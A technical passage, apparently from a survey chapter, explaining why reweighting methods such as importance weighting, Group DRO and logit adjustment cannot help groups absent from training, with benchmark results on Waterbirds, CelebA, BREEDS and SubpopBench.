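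The error for a noisy photograph of a papillon should be lower with the class "dog" than with "fox", even though the model has never trained on papillons.

The argument for this approach is that a standard classifier can stop learning new features once a few suffice to classify the training images with confidence, because the loss is then close to zero. If those few features are specific to the source breeds, the classifier will fail on new breeds. A generative model has to account for the whole image, so it keeps learning the remaining features.

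Li and colleagues found some support for this in a text dataset, where the training signal from the most common examples soon vanished in a standard classifier but not in a generative one. To test two other explanations, they added a generative objective to a standard classifier and made standard image classifiers larger. Neither change helped.

Diffusion models trained on the source images of Living-17 and Entity-30 had higher target accuracy than the networks from 2020 with the same source accuracy, including those with robustness training. The advantage was much larger on Entity-30. Comparing models at the same source accuracy gives stronger evidence than comparing their relative accuracy, because models with higher source accuracy also keep a larger share of it on the target subclasses.

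These results call for caution because the diffusion models in the main experiments work on images compressed by an encoder that was pretrained on other data, which may include the withheld subclasses. Li and colleagues used three other datasets to test a simple encoder that was not pretrained. It did better than the pretrained encoder on two of them, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. They did not report this test for BREEDS.

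The other problem is the amount of computation, which Li and colleagues call impractically high. With 100 noise samples per class, which they use for several other datasets, classifying a single Living-17 image would take 1,700 runs of the network, compared with one for a standard classifier.

### Unlabelled target images

The largest gains come from training on unlabeled target images. *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of doing this, separately and together, with networks that started from random weights.

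In *self-training*, a model first learns from the labelled source images. It then assigns its own labels to the target images and continues to train on both sets. In *contrastive pretraining*, the network first learns features without any labels, by giving different crops of the same photograph similar features. Garg and colleagues did this on source and target images together and then trained the classifier on the source labels. The combined method adds self-training after that. Target accuracy, in %, was:

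| Training | Living-17 | Non-living-26 | Entity-13 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, source only | 60.3 | 45.5 | 68.3 | 55.8 |
| Self-training | 71.3 | 56.8 | 77.9 | 66.4 |
| Contrastive pretraining | 74.1 | 57.0 | 76.6 | 66.0 |
| Both | 82.2 | 62.2 | 81.8 | 72.0 |

The combined method gains between 14 and 22 points over ERM. The ERM scores are two to six points above those of the 2020 ResNet-50, perhaps because Garg and colleagues used stronger random changes to the training images. If so, this ordinary data augmentation raised scores more than any of the four robustness methods did.

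The unlabelled target images seem to matter most. When Garg and colleagues left them out of the contrastive step and then applied self-training, the average over their eight datasets was about the same as with contrastive pretraining alone and roughly five points below the full method. When the labelled and unlabelled images came from the same distribution, adding self-training to contrastive pretraining gained less than one point.

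The two techniques improve different parts of the network. Contrastive pretraining improved the features, raising the target accuracy that the best possible last layer could reach. Self-training mainly made a last layer trained on source labels work better on target images. Garg and colleagues used a simplified mathematical model to show why it helps to do contrastive pretraining first. It strengthens the features that predict the label in both domains, but the classifier still relies partly on features that predict it only in the source. The classifier's initial predictions on target images are accurate enough for self-training to remove that reliance.

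The task in these results is easier than in the original benchmark because the training images include the withheld subclasses, though without labels. The unlabelled pool is also unusually convenient, since every image in it belongs to one of the known superclasses and the superclasses are equally common. Outside a benchmark, someone would first have to collect images from the new setting to have such a pool.

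### Noticing the errors

Su and colleagues found that a model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, falls much less than its accuracy on withheld subclasses, so it gives users little warning of these errors. On Living-17, the accuracy of their ResNet-50 dropped from 89.2% to 56.8%, while its average confidence dropped only from 93.4% to 84.4%.

Falling confidence is a clearer sign of errors under other kinds of image change. When Su and colleagues corrupted the source images, for instance with noise, until accuracy fell as much as it had on the withheld subclasses, confidence fell by 19 points instead of 9. A photograph of a papillon is clear and shows an ordinary-looking animal, so its quality doesn't suggest a problem.

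Rescaling the model's confidence to fit held-out source images, a standard correction, reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the target only from 27.6 to 19.6 points. When low confidence was used to detect new subclasses, a threshold that flagged 5% of images from familiar subclasses caught only 12–16% of those from new ones on BREEDS and a larger ImageNet task.

That larger task has 25 superclasses with very different numbers of training subclasses, and overconfidence was worst on superclasses with few. Calibration stayed good on "dog", which had 117. In a separate test, Su and colleagues found that more subclasses helped even when the number of training images per superclass stayed fixed. With one training subclass per superclass, calibration error rose by 31 points on new subclasses; with four, it rose by 23.

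Estimating a model's overall accuracy on new subclasses is easier than identifying which of its answers are wrong. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, combined a model's predictions with those of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They scored each image by how well the original model agreed with the combined prediction. They then chose a threshold so that the share of labelled source images scoring below it equalled the model's error rate on those images. Their estimate of the target error was the share of target images scoring below the same threshold.

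On the withheld subclasses of Living-17, this estimate was off by 5.4 points on average, compared with 22.1 for the model's average confidence. CLIP may have trained on images of the withheld subclasses, but a good estimate does not require outside knowledge. COTT, an earlier method that uses only the original model's outputs, was off by 7.8 points on Living-17 and was slightly more accurate than the CLIP method on Non-living-26 and Entity-13. An estimate that is off by five to eight points can still reveal a fall from 92% to 58%, but it is too imprecise for choosing between most of the training methods that use no target images.

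## Why reweighting has nothing to act on when a group is missing

Most methods for raising worst-group accuracy are designed for rare groups. They *reweight* the training data, changing the weight of each example or group so that errors on a rare group count more. They cannot do this for a group with no training examples. The reason is easiest to see in the oldest of these methods, *importance weighting*.

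### The weights and the support condition

Write $R_g(\theta)$ for the expected loss on group $g$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. The expected loss on the test distribution is the average of these group losses, weighted by the test shares $\beta_g$. Multiplying and dividing each term by the training share $\alpha_g$ gives

$$R_{\text{test}}(\theta) = \sum_g \beta_g R_g(\theta) = \sum_g \alpha_g \, \frac{\beta_g}{\alpha_g} \, R_g(\theta).$$

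The last expression is the training loss with every example of group $g$ counted $\beta_g / \alpha_g$ times. Anyone who knows the test shares can therefore minimize the test loss using only training examples. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, derive the same identity for individual inputs, with a ratio of densities in place of the ratio of shares.

The step is valid only if $\alpha_g > 0$ wherever $\beta_g > 0$, which is called the *support condition*. A training group that never occurs at test causes no problem, because its weight is zero.

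Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples and a certain group will make up 25% of the test data:

| Group's share of training data | Examples | Weight of each example | Total weight of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

In the first two rows, the weights restore the group to a quarter of the total, but in the second row that quarter comes from a single example. Kouw and Loog warn that a classifier trained with a few very large weights will fit those examples, ignore the others and often generalize badly. They also report that an importance-weighted classifier converges only if the expected squared weight is finite. This expectation is about 6.8 in the first row and 626 in the second, and it grows without limit as the group's share of the training data approaches zero.

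The second row also shows that a dataset can fail the support condition even when its source meets it. If the group makes up 0.01% of the source, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it.

*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) gives a medical example of the last row. A model predicts heart failure from several measurements, including the patient's sex. If the dataset has too few women, one can give women more weight and men less until the balance matches the general population. If it has only men, no choice of weights can do this. In the terms used for Waterbirds, the grid's two cells for women, with and without heart failure, are empty.

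Testing on a second, independently collected dataset may not reveal such a gap. Dockès and colleagues point out that the same recruitment problem can affect every study. If patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, they will be scarce in all the datasets.

A program that computes importance weights will run without an error message when a group is missing, since no training example needs the undefined weight. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, worked out what such a program minimizes. Its objective $J(\theta)$ is lower than the true test loss for every model. With groups, the difference is

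$$R_{\text{test}}(\theta) - J(\theta) = \sum_{g:\, \alpha_g = 0} \beta_g R_g(\theta).$$

If waterbirds on land are missing from training and make up a quarter of the test data, the difference between the test loss and $J$ is a quarter of the model's loss on waterbirds on land. This loss varies between models, so the model with the lowest $J$ need not have the lowest test loss. Two models with the same loss on each of the other three groups get the same $J$, even if one classifies every waterbird on land correctly and the other misclassifies them all.

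### Resampling, Group DRO and logit adjustment

*Resampling* can't make up for a missing group either. It draws examples from some groups more often than from others, which has the same effect as weighting them. Drawing a group's images 25 times as often is equivalent to giving them a weight of 25, but an empty group has no images to draw. Another way to balance the data is to cut every group down to the size of the smallest. If the smallest group is empty, exact balance would mean discarding the whole training set, so in practice one can only balance the groups that are present.

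*Group distributionally robust optimization* (Group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, needs no knowledge of the test shares. It minimizes the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups in the training data. The aim is a low loss on every mixture of these groups. A low loss on each group is enough, because the loss on a mixture is an average of the group losses and so never exceeds the highest of them.

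Yang and colleagues write the ideal version of this objective as a maximum over all groups, including absent ones. The computable version has to omit absent groups, because they have $n_g = 0$ and therefore no average loss. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it faster when the group's loss is higher. An absent group has no measured loss, so the algorithm has nothing to base its weight on.

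Some related methods use no groups and instead aim to perform well on every distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution. However large that distance is, these distributions all exclude the missing group under the definition in Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, because it allows only distributions that give zero probability to whatever has zero probability in training.

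*Logit adjustment* changes the model's scores. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, developed it for data in which some classes are much rarer than others. A *logit* is the score $f_y(x)$ that a model gives class $y$ before it turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training favours common classes, so the method subtracts the logarithm of each class's training share $\pi_y$ and predicts

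$$\arg\max_y \; f_y(x) - \tau \log \pi_y,$$

where $\tau > 0$ sets the strength of the correction. To use it for groups, one can treat each pair of bird and background as a class of its own. With $\tau = 1$, a group with a 1% share gains 4.6 points, and one with a 0.01% share gains 9.2.

When a group's share is zero, the logarithm of that share is minus infinity and the gain is infinite. As Mahajan and colleagues note, a model that fits the training distribution gives an absent group a probability of zero, which corresponds to a score of minus infinity. The adjusted score is then minus infinity plus infinity, which is undefined.

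In another version, Menon and colleagues build the correction into the training loss by multiplying each competing class's score by a power of that class's share of the training data. For an absent group this factor is zero, so its score drops out of the loss and training does not constrain it. Mahajan and colleagues obtain a finite correction for the missing group, but only by assuming that bird and background contribute separately to the image. A later section examines this assumption.

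### Two rules that no weighting can separate

One might still hope that reweighting the groups that are present would lead the model to a rule that also works on the missing one. The Waterbirds grid without waterbirds on land shows why this cannot be relied on. Consider two rules a model could learn:

- *Shape rule*: answer "waterbird" if the bird has the shape of a waterbird, and otherwise "landbird".
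- *Shape-and-water rule*: answer "waterbird" if the bird has the shape of a waterbird and the background is water, and otherwise "landbird".

| Group | In training? | Shape rule | Shape-and-water rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | yes | right | right |
| Landbird on water | yes | right | right |
| Landbird on land | yes | right | right |
| Waterbird on land | no | right | wrong |

Neither rule makes errors on any of the three training groups. If the loss counts errors, each group's loss is zero, so the two rules have the same total loss however the groups are weighted. They also have the same loss under Group DRO, which uses the largest of the three group losses. Adding more images of these groups would not change this. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, never reaches zero, but a large network can bring it arbitrarily close to zero with either rule.

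With real photographs, the shape rule often does worse than the shape-and-water rule instead of tying with it. Some birds are small, blurred or partly hidden, and the shape rule will misclassify a few of them on every background. The shape-and-water rule makes the same mistakes on water but none on land, because every training image with a land background shows a landbird. It therefore has the lower loss under any weighting that gives landbirds on land a positive weight. If their weight is zero, the two rules tie again, so no weighting of the three groups favors the shape rule.

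The choice between the rules must depend on something other than the weighted training loss. It can depend on an assumption about how the data arise, on further data, or on the model's *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some solutions that fit the training data rather than others.

Fang and colleagues give an example in which generalization depends entirely on the model's inductive bias. Four squares form a two-by-two grid, and each contains points of a single colour, red or blue. The model trains on 200 points from the two left-hand squares, where the upper one is red and the lower one blue. The test points come equally from all four squares. The right-hand squares have the same colours as the left-hand ones in one version of the task and the opposite colours in the other.

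Each left-hand square makes up half the training data and a quarter of the test data, so every training point gets the same weight of one half. Importance weighting then has the same solutions as ordinary training. The simplest boundary between red and blue is a horizontal line, which the model extends to the right. That line works very well in the first version but is right only half the time in the second. The training points look the same in both versions, so no method that uses only those points can do well in both.

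### Labelled examples from outside the training support

Fang and colleagues' own method, *generalized importance weighting*, uses further data. It needs a small labelled validation set drawn from the test distribution, including the groups missing from training. Let $\kappa$ be the share of the test distribution that lies within the training support. The test loss splits into two parts:

$$R_{\text{test}}(\theta) = \kappa \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\, w \, \ell \,] + (1 - \kappa) \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outside}}[\, \ell \,].$$

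The first part is ordinary importance weighting, with weights $w$ that match the training data to the part of the test distribution inside the support. The second part is the plain loss on test examples outside the support. If one of the four Waterbirds cells is missing from training and all four are equally common at test time, $\kappa$ is three quarters.

The method has four steps:

1. Train a network briefly on the training data and use it to turn images into features.
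2. Fit a one-class support vector machine to the training features. This is a model that learns which region a set of points occupies.
3. Sort the validation examples into those inside the region and those outside, and take the share inside as the estimate of $\kappa$.
4. Weight the training examples to match the inside ones, and add the outside ones directly to the training loss.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on tasks much like BREEDS. In one, a network trained on images of the handwritten digits 0 to 3 had to classify digits from 0 to 9 as odd or even. In another, a network had to sort small photographs into 20 superclasses after training on two of the five subclasses in each. The method generally outperformed both earlier forms of importance weighting and methods that align the features of training and validation data.

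The validation set in the digit task had only two images per digit. If the sorting is correct, 12 images of the digits 4 to 9 carry 60% of the total weight. So the method works by turning an absent group into a very rare one whose examples are heavily weighted. This is reasonable for someone who can label a dozen images from the new setting, but it doesn't show that weights can replace those images.

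Sorting may also be harder for new combinations than for new digits. A photograph of a waterbird on land shows a familiar kind of bird on a familiar background, and a network that has learned to associate land with landbirds may give it much the same features as a landbird on land. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, mistaking an outside example for an inside one did more harm than the reverse. The sorting step is unnecessary if the validation images come with group labels.

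### When weighting fails although the group is present

Reweighting can also work poorly when the group has training examples. This happens in two well-studied ways, and the remedies for both don't help when the group is absent.

The first occurs in networks large enough to fit every training example. A model with zero loss on every example also has zero loss on every group, so it minimizes both the ERM and Group DRO objectives. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair and the smallest group, blond men, made up 1,387 of 162,770 images. When trained to convergence with standard settings, ERM and Group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group.

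Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain the effect with a linear classifier. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, gradient descent on the usual losses converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest training points. Giving a point a weight of three is the same as including it three times. The copies all sit in the same place, so the nearest points stay the same and the boundary does not move.

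Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for the squared loss. Their result also covers weights that change during training, as in Group DRO, as long as each example's weight converges to a positive value. If two very wide networks start from the same parameters and train for long enough, one with these weights and one with ERM, they make almost the same predictions.

In this case the weights have examples to act on, so a change in the training procedure can restore their effect. One option is *regularization*, which keeps the model from fitting the training data perfectly, for instance by penalizing large parameters. With a strong penalty, Group DRO reached 86.7% on the worst group of CelebA, compared with 37.8% for ERM. Zhai and colleagues add that the penalty must be large enough to lower training performance significantly. Wang and colleagues instead changed the loss function so that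 it falls off more slowly for examples the model already gets right. With the same kind of reweighting, this raised test accuracy by up to 9% over cross-entropy.

These remedies depend on having examples. The full Waterbirds training set includes 56 waterbirds on land, which contradict the shape-and-water rule. A large network can keep the rule and memorize the 56 images as exceptions, in which case their weight hardly matters. Regularization makes memorizing harder, and a high weight on those images then favours the shape rule. Without the images, the shape-and-water rule has no exceptions, so reweighting has nothing to correct, even with a stronger penalty or a different loss. Wang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming the support condition.

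The second failure concerns groups that are present but unlabelled. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* considers Group DRO when one group is left out of the objective but its examples are still in the population. It proves that, for at least one choice of the omitted group, either ERM already solves the incomplete problem, so Group DRO need not improve on ERM, or some solution of the incomplete problem has a higher loss on the omitted group than ERM does. The result does not mean that leaving out a group always harms it.

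An ordinary model tends to misclassify examples from an unlabelled group, so its errors can help locate them. The method in the same paper takes a model trained with ERM and gives more weight to held-out examples whose true label the model assigned a low probability. It then uses those weights to learn a small correction to the model's scores, without needing to know which group each example belongs to. If a group is missing from the data altogether, it has no misclassified examples to upweight.

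### Help without control

Reweighting can still help an absent group. In the Waterbirds grid, landbirds on water are counterexamples to the rule that a water background means a waterbird. Giving them more weight pushes the network to learn the bird's shape, which it may then also use on land backgrounds. This isn't guaranteed, because the two rules tie on the training groups, but the network's inductive bias may favour the better one.

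We can use a small example from Mahajan and colleagues to calculate how much depends on the weights. Each "image" is two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background. Let the first number average $-1$ for waterbirds and $+1$ for landbirds, and the second average $-1$ for land and $+1$ for water, each with a standard deviation of 1. The groups overlap, so no classifier is perfect. If all four groups were equally common in training, the best classifier would use only the first number and classify 84% of each group correctly.

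With waterbirds on land removed, the best classifier for the remaining three groups depends on their weights, and so does its accuracy on the missing group:

| Weights of the three training groups | Accuracy on waterbirds on land |
|---|---|
| All equal | 46% |
| Waterbirds on water doubled | 56% |
| Landbirds on land doubled | 37% |

Doubling the weight of waterbirds on water makes the classifier more likely to predict "waterbird" on any background, which happens to help the missing group. Group DRO would also raise this weight, because the classifier does worst on waterbirds on water when the weights are equal. But accuracy remains far below 84%, and the training loss doesn't show whether changing the weights has helped or harmed the missing group. Results also vary on real datasets. When Mahajan and colleagues removed groups from training, Group DRO did much better than ERM on the worst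 group of CelebA but no better on Waterbirds.

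## What happens to robust training methods when groups are missing

Reweighting gives no control over a group that is absent from training, but it can still help that group indirectly. Only experiments can show how often it does, and two large comparisons provide evidence. In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets, three of which have groups absent from training. In 2025, Mahajan and colleagues took datasets in which every group has training examples and deleted one group at a time.

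### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, SubpopBench, has six datasets of photographs, three of chest X-rays and three of text. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate, picked the one that did best on validation data and used it to train again from three random starting points. In total, they trained more than 10,000 models.

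The main results are for the case where the attributes are unlabelled, so methods designed to balance groups balance classes instead. Three of the 20 methods need attribute labels to run, which leaves 17.

To find out where balancing helps, Yang and colleagues treated each network as two parts, its features and its last layer. They trained each part either in the ordinary way or with balanced data. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in points, averaged over the datasets with each type of shift:

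| Part trained with balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

Balancing the last layer helps a great deal against spurious correlation and class imbalance. Under attribute generalization, the type of shift that covers absent groups, balancing either part of the model lowers performance by 0.4 points.

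The scores of individual methods follow the same pattern. *ReWeight* weights each example by the inverse of its class's size, and *ReSample* draws equally from all classes. *CRT* trains a network in the ordinary way and then retrains its last layer with class-balanced draws, while *ReWeightCRT* does the same with weights. *DFR* retrains the last layer on a balanced set of validation images. The table compares their worst-group accuracy (in %) on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with very unequal classes but no absent group, and on the three datasets with absent groups:

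| Method | CheXpert | Living-17 | ImageNetBG | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 41.7 | 27.7 | 76.8 | 35.0 |
| ReWeight | 73.7 | 27.7 | 76.8 | 25.0 |
| ReSample | 74.3 | 31.4 | 77.7 | 30.6 |
| Group DRO | 74.7 | 31.1 | 76.4 | 31.1 |
| CRT | 74.6 | 31.1 | 78.2 | 33.3 |
| ReWeightCRT | 75.1 | 33.1 | 77.5 | 33.3 |
| DFR | 75.8 | 26.3 | 74.4 | 38.0 |

On CheXpert, each of these methods gains at least 32 points over ERM. On the other three datasets, the largest gain is 5.4 points, and many methods do worse than ERM.

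Yang and colleagues also ran a version with attribute labels and picked the settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set. This shows the best each method could do with ideal settings. Even then, they found almost no gains under attribute generalization.

### Equal weights and small test groups

On Living-17, ReWeight and ERM have exactly the same score, 27.7%, with the same spread of 1.1 points between runs. This is no coincidence. The breeds and species that serve as groups have no labels in this experiment, so ReWeight can only weight the 17 superclasses. Each superclass has 2,340 of the 39,780 training images, so the weight of every example is

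$$w = \frac{39{,}780}{17 \times 2{,}340} = 1.$$

With all weights equal to one, ReWeight is ordinary ERM. The nine ImageNetBG classes are also equal in size, and the two methods tie there.

The loss of 0.4 points under attribute generalization is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the three datasets behind that average already had balanced classes and so could not show whether balancing helps. The third, NICO++, has unequal classes, but they differ little in size.

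Because the weights are equal, reweighting also can't explain ReWeightCRT's score of 33.1% on Living-17. Its second stage only trains the last layer for longer on the same images. ReSample draws equally from each class, which gives the same mix of images as ordinary training when all classes are the same size. Its lead of 3.7 points over ERM must have some other cause, such as the settings that the random search happened to find. Group DRO's lead is similar, at 3.4 points, so it could easily have the same cause.

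The test set adds more noise. Living-17 has no labelled attributes, so "worst group" here means the worst of the 17 superclasses, each of which has 100 test images. A score near 30% therefore has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The spreads that Yang and colleagues report do not include this error, because they come from models scored on the same images. Using the same images makes comparisons between methods somewhat more reliable, but a lead of 5.4 points is still a difference of only about five images.

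Taking the minimum also lowers the score. If a model's true accuracy were 60% on all 17 superclasses, the lowest of the 17 measured scores would average about 51%. So the 27.7% for ERM is not comparable with the average target accuracies of 58% that Santurkar and colleagues found on Living-17.

Results on NICO++ are even noisier. Yang and colleagues set aside 50 test images for each class-context pair with enough data, so accuracy on those pairs is always a multiple of 2%. CRT's worst-group accuracy was 33.3% in all three runs, so its worst group must have been one of the 23 pairs absent from training, which have fewer test images.

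These 23 pairs have about 630 test images in total, an average of roughly 28 per pair, but some may have only a handful. If the worst pair had six images, one more correct answer would raise the score from 33.3% to 50%.

### Deleting one group at a time

Mahajan and colleagues designed a more direct test, which works on any dataset with labelled groups:

1. Delete one group from the training and validation sets.
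2. Leave the test set as it is, with all groups.
3. Train the model, choose its settings on the remaining validation groups, and measure worst-group accuracy.
4. Repeat this for every group and average the results.

These experiments used networks pretrained on other data and tried five random settings for each method. Unlike in the main SubpopBench results, Group DRO could use the group labels.

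Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, the datasets include MetaShift, with cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" tend to go with contradiction. CivilComments is about spotting toxic online comments, with groups defined by the demographic identities that the comments mention. Worst-group accuracy, in %, was:

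| Dataset | ERM, all groups | ERM, one deleted | Group DRO, all groups | Group DRO, one deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3 | 43.0 | 87.3 | 42.3 |
| CelebA | 52.0 | 39.0 | 91.0 | 67.8 |
| MetaShift | 63.0 | 60.5 | 80.7 | 63.8 |
| MultiNLI | 68.0 | 7.5 | 57.0 | 34.3 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 55.9 | 64.7 | 61.6 |

On Waterbirds, Group DRO beats ERM by 25 points when all groups are present but does not beat it when one group is deleted. Both methods then score below 50%, the level of random guessing. On CelebA, Group DRO also loses more than 20 points but stays far ahead of ERM.

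### Why Waterbirds and CelebA differ

The averages hide large differences between the deletions. The next table shows each one separately, with the number of training images it removes:

| Deleted group | Images removed | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 67.0 | 59.7 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 28.0 | 11.7 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 38.3 | 67.0 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 38.7 | 31.0 |
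| Dark-haired woman | 71,629 | 37.7 | 75.0 |
| Dark-haired man | 66,874 | 86.7 | 72.7 |
| Blond woman | 22,880 | 4.0 | 71.7 |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 27.7 | 51.7 |

Group DRO and ERM tie on Waterbirds only when results are averaged over the four choices of missing group. Group DRO beats ERM by almost 29 points when waterbirds on land are missing, and scores lower in the other three cases. However, its result without waterbirds on water varies so much between runs that the difference there may be chance.

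Landbirds on water in Waterbirds and dark-haired women in CelebA both belong to the common class but have the attribute that usually goes with the other class. When these groups are deleted from training, the only images that contradict a rule based on background are the 56 waterbirds on land, and the only ones that contradict a rule based on gender are the 1,387 blond men. Group DRO can put a large weight on the contradicting images in both datasets, which raises worst-group accuracy by 37 points on CelebA but lowers it by 16 on Waterbirds.

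A likely reason is the number of these images. A large network can memorize 56 photographs and still classify everything else by background, but learning hair colour is easier than memorizing 1,387 faces. The extra weight on waterbirds also makes the model more likely to predict "waterbird", which is wrong for the missing landbirds. Mahajan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the datasets differ in other ways too. For example, hair colour may be easier to detect than the features that separate waterbirds from landbirds.

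Part of Group DRO's lead on CelebA comes from one case in which a class becomes rare. Deleting blond women leaves blond men as the only blond faces, about 1% of the training set. ERM can then almost ignore the class, and ERM's worst-group accuracy falls to 4.0%. Group DRO's weights can correct this because the class still has training examples. Without this case, Group DRO's average lead on CelebA would be about 16 points instead of 29.

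Deleting a group can even make the task easier. On CelebA, ERM's worst-group accuracy rises from 52.0% with all groups present to 86.7% when dark-haired men are deleted. The model learns from the full training set that men have dark hair, and the deletion removes that pattern. All the remaining men are blond, but there are too few of them for the opposite rule to help much in training.

Deleting landbirds on land removes 73% of the Waterbirds training images and makes landbirds the rarer class. A change in the score therefore reflects the smaller dataset and the new class balance as well as the absence of the group.

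### Text, logit adjustment and coloured digits

On MultiNLI, Group DRO's advantage over ERM depends on whether the deleted sentences contain negation words. When they do, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 57–74%, compared with 14–20% for ERM. When they don't, both methods score 0–2%. The affected class then appears in training only with negation words, and the models almost never predict it for sentences without them.

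A shortage of remaining examples does not explain this failure. Each class still has at least 1,521 sentences with negation, whereas 1,387 blond men were enough for Group DRO to reach 71.7% with no blond women in the training data. It may be harder for the network to separate the meaning of a sentence from its negation words than to separate hair colour from gender.

The MultiNLI baseline may also be weaker than it should be. With all groups present, Group DRO scored 57.0% here, but it reached 76.0% in SubpopBench when it had group labels. Five random settings may have been too few to find a good one.

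Mahajan and colleagues also tested two methods based on logit adjustment, which corrects a model's scores for how common each group is. These did much better than Group DRO on Waterbirds and worse on CelebA:

| Dataset, one group deleted | Group DRO | Logit correction | Supervised logit adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 42.3 | 75.5 | 77.3 |
| CelebA | 67.8 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| MetaShift | 63.8 | 68.2 | 63.0 |
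| MultiNLI | 34.3 | 54.3 | 55.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.6 | 65.7 | 65.6 |

So not every method that uses group labels collapses on Waterbirds as Group DRO does. But logit adjustment is not a general solution, since both versions fall to about 21% on CelebA when blond women are missing. Mahajan and colleagues' own method, which the next section explains, had the highest average on all of these datasets.

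*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on ColorMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits in which two labels and two colours form four groups. The groups made up 50%, 0%, 10% and 40% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy was 9.7% for ERM, 16.3% for resampling and 44.1% for Group DRO. As on CelebA, Group DRO was far better than ERM, but it remained below the 50% expected from guessing.

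Park and colleagues' own method, SCER, reached 59.6%. It estimates how colour affects the features by comparing the average features of groups with the same label but different colours, and estimates the label's effect by comparing groups with the same colour but different labels. SCER then adds terms to the training loss that push the last layer to rely less on the colour differences and more on the label differences. Three of the four groups are enough to estimate both, which may be why the method still works with one group missing.

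### Choosing a model without the missing group

All of these methods have settings that someone must choose, usually by comparing models on validation data. If a group is truly absent, the validation data has no examples of it.

The standard version of NICO++ does have some: the 23 pairs absent from training account for about 300 of its 8,726 validation images. Mahajan and colleagues removed these images and compared the results. Nothing else changed, because the pairs were already missing from training:

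| Method on NICO++ | Absent pairs in validation set | Absent pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| Group DRO | 33.7 | 36.7 |
| Supervised logit adjustment | 35.3 | 33.0 |

The differences are small and go in both directions, so there is no sign that the extra images helped. They were unlikely to help because Mahajan and colleagues chose settings by the average accuracy over all 360 groups, and the 23 missing groups make up only 6% of that average. In a dataset with four groups, one missing group would make up a quarter.

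Validation images from the missing groups matter more if a method trains on them. DFR scores 38.0% on NICO++, the best of the 17 methods in SubpopBench. But it retrains its last layer on validation images that include the 23 pairs missing from the training set, so these groups are rare for DFR rather than absent.

Living-17 does not appear to have this problem. Its training and validation sets together contain 44,200 images, exactly 1,300 for each of the 34 source subclasses, so the target subclasses are only in the test set.

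Yang and colleagues also studied how to decide when to stop training if the validation set has no attribute labels. They compared several criteria with an ideal one that uses worst-group accuracy on the test set. The table shows how many points each criterion lost relative to the ideal:

| Stop training at | Living-17 | ImageNetBG | NICO++ | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.6 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
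| Highest overall accuracy | 4.5 | 0.9 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Smallest accuracy gap between classes | 5.1 | 2.8 | 27.2 | 5.5 |

On all three datasets with absent groups, worst-class accuracy is the best guide to when to stop training. On Living-17, using it comes within 1.6 points of the ideal without any images of the target subclasses, so stopping at the wrong time is unlikely to be the main reason the methods made so little progress there.

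### Diverse prototypical ensembles

Two years after SubpopBench, *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reported much higher scores on the three SubpopBench datasets with absent groups. Its method replaces the last layer of a network with several simple classifiers that rely on different features. If one fails on an unfamiliar group, the others may still get it right.

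The method first trains a network with ERM and freezes its features. Each of the new classifiers then learns one *prototype* per class, a point in the space of features that stands for the class. For an image $x$ with features $f(x)$, classifier $j$ gives class $y$ the probability

$$P_j(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(-D(f(x),\, p_j^{(y)})\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(-D(f(x),\, p_j^{(k)})\big)},$$

where $p_j^{(y)}$ is its prototype for class $y$ and $D$ measures distance. An image thus tends to get the class of the nearest prototype. The final prediction averages the probabilities from 15 classifiers.

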